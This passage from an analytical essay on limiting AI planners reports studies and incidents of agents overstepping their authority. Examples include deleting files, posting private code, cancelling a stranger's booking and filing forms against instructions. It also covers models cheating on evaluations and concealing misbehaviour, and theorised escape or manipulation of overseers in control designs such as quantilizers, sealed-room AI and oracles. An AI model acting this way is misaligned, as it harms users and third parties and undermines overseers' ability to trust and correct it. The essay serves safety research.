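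Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the finished program had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

The translation supports Drexler's premise that practical tasks come to an end, since it had a fixed subject and was finished when every test passed. But a bounded task can now be enormous, and any limit loose enough to allow this one would also let a planner work for 11 days. Some useful work also has no end date, even when each task within it is bounded. For example, since the translation, Bun's developers have run a program day and night that searches for bugs and sends them to Claude, which proposes repairs for people to review.

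Sumner used both instructions and enforced limits. When copies of Claude began interfering with one another's files, he had the workflows tell the copies never to run certain commands. For tests that could exhaust the whole machine, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The machine then ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

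### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues built 286 test tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Each task could be finished without overstepping, unlike those in *PropensityBench*, where the permitted tool never worked. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, with a five-minute deadline for each run.

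The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6 percent for the worst. In one task, the user wanted to know why some code wouldn't compile and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post sensitive code there, then reported the correct fix.

The rate probably overstates how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks around known failures. It may also miss some overreach, because the judges looked only for actions listed in advance. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same rate, 19.5 percent, for coding agents on harmless requests, but its tests were also designed to find situations that produce overreach, so the agreement is weak evidence.

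Limits on time and steps didn't prevent these failures. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its own workspace. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and kept exploring until the step limit ended the run.

Systems overreached in 19.3 percent of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1 percent at high effort, so more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Drexler's argument suggests that a cleverer system should more often recognize when an extra step isn't worth taking. This result doesn't support his argument, though longer reasoning is only one part of being clever.

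A time limit gives an agent fewer chances to overstep its assignment. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of overstepping in each hour, independently of the others. Over 11 days of continuous work (264 hours), the chance that it oversteps at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁶⁴, or about 93 percent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) raises a similar concern about a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed and paused access while it worked on new tests and monitoring.

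The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has studied AI behaviour outside the laboratory by searching conversations that users shared publicly. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* reports that the centre's first study covered more than 183,000 transcripts and found 698 incidents in which AI systems acted against users' intentions or concealed what they had done. These figures don't give a reliable failure rate, because people are more likely to share a disaster than a routine success. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold in five months, while general discussion of the subject rose 1.7-fold. The total has since levelled off, but the more serious incidents have increased from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days.

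ITWeb also describes a Melbourne software developer who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent replied that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place while testing what it could do. It could not undo the cancellation. The goal was very narrow, but the agent still removed an obstacle to it in a way that harmed a stranger.

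### When cheating counts as success

The 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR treats cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained an expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

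| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, which is the standard method, 67 percent if the cheating attempts are left out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The model's 50 percent horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the standard method and above 16 hours under the other two.

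According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people at most about a day, so the highest estimate is far beyond anything METR tested. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

Each task had a narrow goal and a definite end, but the model still looked for ways to pass without doing the work. The closest equivalent in the traffic example is the draft that changes which deaths count. METR also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that the problems were so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse ones. It would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

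In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorization without checking back in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorization, or on telling users what it had done.

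Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If that is right, developers who train agents to be more persistent may also get more overreach.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of the trade-off Jain describes. Among their 24 combinations, those that completed more tasks were neither more nor less likely to overstep. But three of the four models completed about 95 percent of the tasks, which left little variation to compare, and the tasks were short. The trade-off could still matter for long jobs with real obstacles.

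### Why agents overstep

Unclear instructions explain some of this overstepping. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks in two versions that were identical except that one stated what the user had authorized. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with the statement, but did so 17.1 percent of the time without it. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy up five files, and it deleted them all, including the only copy of some passwords for a live system.

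Qu and colleagues treat an explicit statement of the boundaries as a problem for measurement, because an agent that has it no longer needs to work them out. For a client this is good news, since it suggests that an agent often does stay within its assignment if the client spells out the bounds. Drexler's conventional task description spells them out by specifying the scope of action and the permitted side effects.

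In a similar case, Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He then told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem was gone within hours. He could correct the instruction because he saw the result almost immediately, whereas a city may not discover a loophole in a ten-year plan until much later.

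Clear instructions don't always keep AI systems within their assignments, though. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had submitted a federal form against instructions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations that AISI ran with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra took serious unsanctioned actions in 29.2 percent of runs, sometimes despite an explicit limit on scope, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

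Another explanation is that training rewards high scores regardless of how the model gets them. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fits this well, and OpenAI seems to think training can at least help with GPT-6.1 Astra's problems. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards correct behaviour. Qu and colleagues note that their agents overstepped even though the tasks offered no reward to exploit. Training could still be a cause, because a model may keep a habit that was rewarded during training.

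This explanation fits Drexler's point that what developers select for affects how a system behaves. But selecting for task performance also selects for overreach whenever overreach improves the score and nobody penalizes it.

A simpler possibility is that an agent understands the limit but treats it as another obstacle. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) distinguishes this from misreading the scope, because the agent keeps a legitimate goal but finds a workaround that exceeds its authority. Paul Cragg, a security company's chief technology officer, combines both explanations in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. He says that such systems optimize for completing the task and don't reliably understand boundaries that an employee would take for granted. OpenAI described its agents' actions against another company in July 2026 as a by-product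 of trying to solve a test, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

If agents do treat limits as obstacles, an agent with a bounded goal may still use unbounded means, as the broomstick and road-safety board examples showed. But most of the overreach in these cases served the assigned task, so Drexler can fairly say that it differs from a machine pursuing its own agenda. There are odd exceptions. In one that OpenAI disclosed in November, according to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

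The model alone doesn't fully explain how often an agent oversteps its assignment. In the study by Qu and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in between 1.1 and 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the software framework around it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had much lower rates than the other frameworks. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between OpenHands and two other frameworks, perhaps because their test deliberately left forbidden actions open to the agent. In their study, agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. Asking may have prevented some mistakes, or the more cautious agents may have asked more often.

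### From conduct to written plans

These cases are indirect evidence about planners, because the agents in them could act. Yue had asked hers for a plan, a list of emails to archive or delete. If the agent could have written the list but not changed the inbox, a bad suggestion would have wasted a few seconds of her time. The gym member could likewise have refused to cancel a stranger's booking if the agent had only suggested it. Requiring a person to carry out each step would have prevented much of the harm in these examples.

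But it wouldn't necessarily remove the board from the traffic plan, because the council might read that step and like it. We also can't tell from these studies how often a planner would suggest such a board. A model could be prone to deleting too many files without being prone to designing institutions to outlast their opponents, or the reverse.

The Bun translation is a small piece of direct evidence, because it began with a written plan. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide that other copies of Claude followed during the 11 days of work. Copies of Claude reviewed the guide for errors, and Sumner also read it. He describes the guide as only matching patterns in one language with patterns in the other. Drexler would predict this, but the project also had exact tests and no council that might cancel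 it, so a plan to gain control over anyone would have been useless.

Researchers could test planners more directly by adapting Zhang and colleagues' method. They could give models a series of ten-year problems, list in advance the powers the client has not granted, and count the plans that rely on them. Some problems would need to include opponents who might stop the programme, so that taking control would improve the chance of success. Researchers could also vary the planning time and the scoring horizon separately to see which changes the plans.

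## Which further restrictions would put a provable cap on a plan?

Tests of planners could show how often they rely on powers that the client hasn't granted, but not what they would do on untested problems. A proof can cover those problems if its assumptions hold. Researchers have worked out such arguments for systems that pick at random from the better options in a trusted collection, systems that earn their rewards inside a sealed room, and systems that can only choose from a list.

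### Picking at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to maximizers whose goals leave out things people care about, such as a system told to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, a source of plans that people already trust. For the traffic problem, this might be the plans that experienced road engineers would write. The quantilizer ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, giving more weight to plans the engineers would write more often.

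Each plan in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base, and the rest become impossible. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely. If we multiply each plan's probability by the harm it would do and add up the results, we get

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base / q

If one in a billion of the engineers' plans would cause a catastrophe, and the quantilizer keeps the top thousandth, the risk is at most one in a million. This cap holds even if nobody knows what the catastrophe would be or how to recognize it, which is an advantage over a penalty for side effects.

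The same limit applies to good plans. A brilliant plan that the engineers would write one time in a million turns up at most one time in a thousand, and a plan that they would never write doesn't turn up at all. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the trade-off looks like this:

| Share of plans kept | Average score | Highest possible risk of catastrophe |
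|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 1 in a billion |
| Top tenth | 68 | 1 in 100 million |
| Top thousandth | 84 | 1 in a million |
| Top millionth | 99 | 1 in 1,000 |

The bound is much less useful for everyday harms. Suppose the engineers' plans do an average of 1 point of harm that the score leaves out. If a quantilizer keeps the top fifth of plans, its average score is 64 and its hidden harm averages at most 5 points, which leaves at least 59. If it keeps the top hundredth, its average score rises to 77, but its hidden harm could average 100 points. The actual harm may be far smaller, but the department doesn't know enough about the base to rule out 100.

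*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method offers a better guarantee than quantilization when the hidden effects are harmful and designers know only their average under the base distribution. A method that gives any weight to plans outside the base has no guarantee, because the known average doesn't cover them.

### When the base is not safe

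The quantilizer's bound is only as good as the base distribution it samples from. Some engineers might well suggest the permanent road-safety board. If one plan in 10,000 includes the board, and those plans score highest, they make up a tenth of the top thousandth. A quantilizer that picks at random from that top thousandth then has a 10 percent chance of giving the department a plan with the board, about the same as a planner that picks the best of 1,000 drafts.

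The bound becomes useless if strong optimization produced the base. Suppose the department uses a model that developers trained on the results of ten-year programmes, and one in ten of its drafts includes the board. The bound on the probability that the chosen plan includes the board is then a thousand times one in ten, or 100. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound excludes nothing, and every plan in the top thousandth might include the board. Keeping the top thousandth adds about 10 bits of optimization to whatever amortized optimization has already put into the model.

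The department also has to apply the rule to complete plans rather than to each step. Suppose a plan has 50 steps with ten equally likely options each, and the planner picks from the top tenth at every step. The top tenth is just the best option, so the planner always writes the highest-scoring of 10⁵⁰ plans. This makes it a maximizer, even though it never made any option more than ten times as likely at any step.

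Quantilizing whole plans is slow but possible. In an hour, a thousand copies of the model can finish 13,000 drafts, and the department could pick one of the best 13 at random. The expected number of drafts that match a given plan is 13,000 times the plan's base probability, and each of those drafts has at most a 1 in 13 chance of being picked. The plan therefore becomes at most 1,000 times as likely, so the bound still holds exactly. A department with one copy of the model gets only 13 drafts in an hour, so it can't be more selective than one in 13.

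A provable cap also requires that the effects left out of the score be harmful or at most slightly good. Suppose half the engineers' plans do 100 points of hidden good and half do 100 points of hidden harm, so the base looks harmless on average. If the harmful plans score higher, a quantilizer that keeps the top half will do 100 points of harm every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation of the base has a guarantee.

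Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor substitute for the real aim. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, and an ordinary optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved the real aim better than optimizers in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they kept the top hundredth. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task for which the guarantee holds. The quantilizers learned the base from a few hundred or a few thousand human demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

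It isn't obvious how to build a quantilizer into a large model, rather than sorting the model's drafts afterwards. A reply to a reader of the newsletter from the research group Forethought describes training one as an open problem.

### A planner in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) restrict what a system can affect before it gets its reward in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their design, *boxed myopic AI*, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The work is divided into episodes, and the system tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the remaining steps earn no reward.

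Anything the system might cause outside the room would therefore happen too late to affect the reward it is working for, so power over the outside world is useless to it, however intelligent it is. A deadline alone doesn't achieve this, because a planner that stopped after an hour but got its reward ten years later would have a reason to influence everything in between.

The system still has to learn that its rewards work this way, and a clever one might theorize instead that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then trick the operator into starting some process, once outside the room, that changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits all the past evidence as well as the true one does.

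Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter deal with this by making the system favour theories that need little memory to predict events within an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a theory's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½ and the tampering theory needs 20 more cells than the true one, it starts with about a millionth of the true theory's weight, other things being equal.

The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate theory in which outside events influence the current rewards needs more memory than the true theory. This is plausible, because such a theory has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Given this assumption, the paper proves that, from some point on, the system will probably always use a theory in which outside events can't affect the current episode's rewards. The probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The paper calls a system that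 plans with such a theory *unambitious*. It also proves that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes, but less and less often.

The theorem sets no bound on how long "eventually" takes, so it doesn't limit what the system does in its first thousand episodes. Cohen and colleagues give informal reasons to expect that the system would learn about the door before it knew enough about the world to make elaborate plans. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it has to consider an enormous range of theories, including a correct model of the entire world. Cohen and colleagues hope that people building practical systems can borrow the design.

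Training might not produce the right kind of myopia in practice, though. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe question-answering system and may be close to sufficient. Ideally the system would take no account of any effect of its own answers, but according to the post, this is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knows how to make training produce it more often.

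A more basic problem for a planner is that the operator leaves the room with the plan. The theorem covers what the system has a reason to bring about, but not what happens when a city follows its advice. If the operator gives higher rewards to plans that look more likely to halve road deaths, the plan with the board will score higher than the ordinary one. As with MONA, the plan's content depends on what the overseer notices and approves of.

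Cohen and colleagues accept that their system has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They don't think this is dangerous, because people can discover that a solution was faulty, come back better informed, and ask the system for the best argument against its next proposal. That makes sense for a faulty proof, but it helps less when a ten-year plan has already created a board nobody can dissolve.

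They take blackmail more seriously. The system could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

### Putting simpler theories first

The 2019 paper does not fully settle how much weight each theory should start with. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) answers the remaining part. Algorithmic information theory measures how complex something is by the programs that can produce it. The 2021 paper treats each theory as a program and gives simpler programs more starting weight.

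The new version also counts memory differently. A program can store information in its internal states as well as in memory cells, so doubling the number of states now counts as adding one cell. Otherwise, a theory that tracked the outside world might avoid the penalty by storing the extra information in its states.

The paper includes a small test of the memory assumption, which looked for the smallest neural network among the agents that performed better than average on each of ten simulated control tasks. A pendulum described by three numbers needed a layer of 8 units, while two walking robots, each described by 24 numbers, needed 400 and 1,600. This fits the idea that larger environments take more memory, but the fourfold difference between the two robots must have some other cause. The test also doesn't cover the assumption's case of a world that contains the room, because none of the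 ten task environments contains another environment. The paper presents the test only as a sign that researchers can study the assumption empirically.

The 2021 paper also describes two variants meant to produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. In one, two systems in the same room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the system earns its score by improving the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator gives a probability for some future event, and the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If a conversation raises the operator's probability from 50 to 90 percent for an event that happens, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11.

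This second variant might suit the transport department. The operator would leave the room better able to predict which measures reduce deaths, and the department's staff would still write the plan.

### Choosing from a list

The most direct way to limit a plan is to limit what the planner can say. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study *oracles*, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. As a deliberate worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can't give such an answer because it has to choose from a list that people have checked.

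An output of *k* bits can pick out at most 2ᵏ plans, so with ten bits the department can offer the system 1,024 prewritten plans. Whatever the system chooses, the harm can't exceed that of the worst plan on the list. If none of the plans includes the board, the department won't get the board. This bound holds for every choice, regardless of the system's intelligence, training or aims, whereas the quantilizer's bound holds only on average.

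However, somebody has to know how bad the worst plan is. Reading 1,024 plans of forty pages each, at two minutes a page, would take one person about 1,365 hours. The reader also has to consider each plan under the worst conditions in which the system might choose it. Closing a main bridge for repairs might be fine in most years but disastrous in a year with a flood that the system can predict and the department can't.

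The system is less useful because it can't invent anything. It adds at most 10 bits of selection to what people have already written.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the department could avoid writing a list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing any shorter message. This might work for stock prices, but "Abolish elections" is only 17 characters long, or 136 bits at 8 bits per character.

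Safe answers can also become dangerous in combination. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but the complete 10-bit answer may not be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. They also require that an oracle optimize only for the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over its answers to several questions.

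One request a week, at 10 bits each, adds up to about 5,200 bits over ten years, enough for 650 characters of text. If the department had to wait for the results of each answer before asking again, it could ask about one question a decade for ten-year plans.

Some questions are bad even for an oracle with a safe list, because naming an answer can make it come true. If the department asks the oracle which plan will still have the council's support in ten years, its answer may win support for the plan it names. Answers are also hard to judge. To choose a research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one from the list, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. A country could do the same with two similar cities, if it was willing to give one of them a randomly chosen plan.

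### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give answers of any length. Most of the time, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with no reward. Occasionally, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the actual outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can't gain by manipulating its readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

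They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 once people saw the prediction. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody saw its predictions, but the predictions people saw stayed wrong.

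This design can't easily write plans, because a plan that nobody reads has no results to reward. It could forecast the results of plans that people have written, as long as the city still carried out the plan when the forecast was hidden. That would give the department estimates for its menu of options from a system with no incentive to influence the department's choice, but it wouldn't limit what the options contained.

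*Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, describes drawbacks of both designs. People can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify their terms, which would be a problem for a department that didn't quite know what it wanted from its roads. A counterfactual oracle's answer is also about a world in which nobody read it.

### What happens if the planner gets faster

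Suppose new machines let the planner do a million times as much computation in its hour for the same $50. The $50 budget and the one-hour deadline haven't changed, but they now exclude much less. A planner that keeps its best draft gains up to 20 bits, and a search that used to take a century now takes less than an hour.

Even with more computation, a quantilizer that keeps the top thousandth of plans makes no plan more than 1,000 times as likely as the base distribution does. The extra computation can only improve its estimates of which plans belong in the top thousandth. A planner limited to 1,024 prewritten plans still has only those 1,024 to choose from. In the sealed room, a faster system still can't affect the outside world in time to increase its reward, as long as the room stays sealed.

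Quantilizers and lists provably cap a plan by tying it to something outside the planner, either the record of a trusted source or the judgement of whoever checked the list. If engineers write 1,000 plans at random from their usual range and a system picks one, no plan is more than 1,000 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single random draw from that range, just as with a quantilizer. People check every plan on a list in advance, but with a quantilizer they can rely on the source and read only the chosen plan.

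The sealed room ties the reward to the end of the episode, which a plain deadline doesn't do.

### Limiting what the planner can do at all

Supporters of *bounded AI*, an approach proposed in 2025, would limit a system's abilities. They imagine a middle range of capability, where a system could deliver much of what people want from superintelligence but lacks the combination of abilities that would make it a catastrophic risk. Its effects should stay within a chosen field, and people should be able to interrupt it before those effects become unacceptable. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a powerful system that already fits. They also point out that a model for drug research doesn't need to know about politics.

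No theorem shows that the middle range exists, and the proposal itself presents its existence as a conjecture. Part of the evidence was that models in early 2025 had very uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. But those gaps were unintended results of training, and developers have been trying to close them since.

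Critics doubt that anyone knows how to build a system that reasons superbly in one field but can't reason well about others. They also object that companies and governments would keep building more powerful systems, no matter what the bounded ones had already achieved. The reply is that the perceived benefits of riskier systems depend partly on the alternatives, so good bounded systems might weaken the case for building the riskier ones.

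The proposal excludes high-risk fields that people understand poorly, because nobody could say in advance which effects would be safe. It also warns about fields where useful abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones. The ten-year traffic plan is at least partly in this category, because its planner has to understand city politics.
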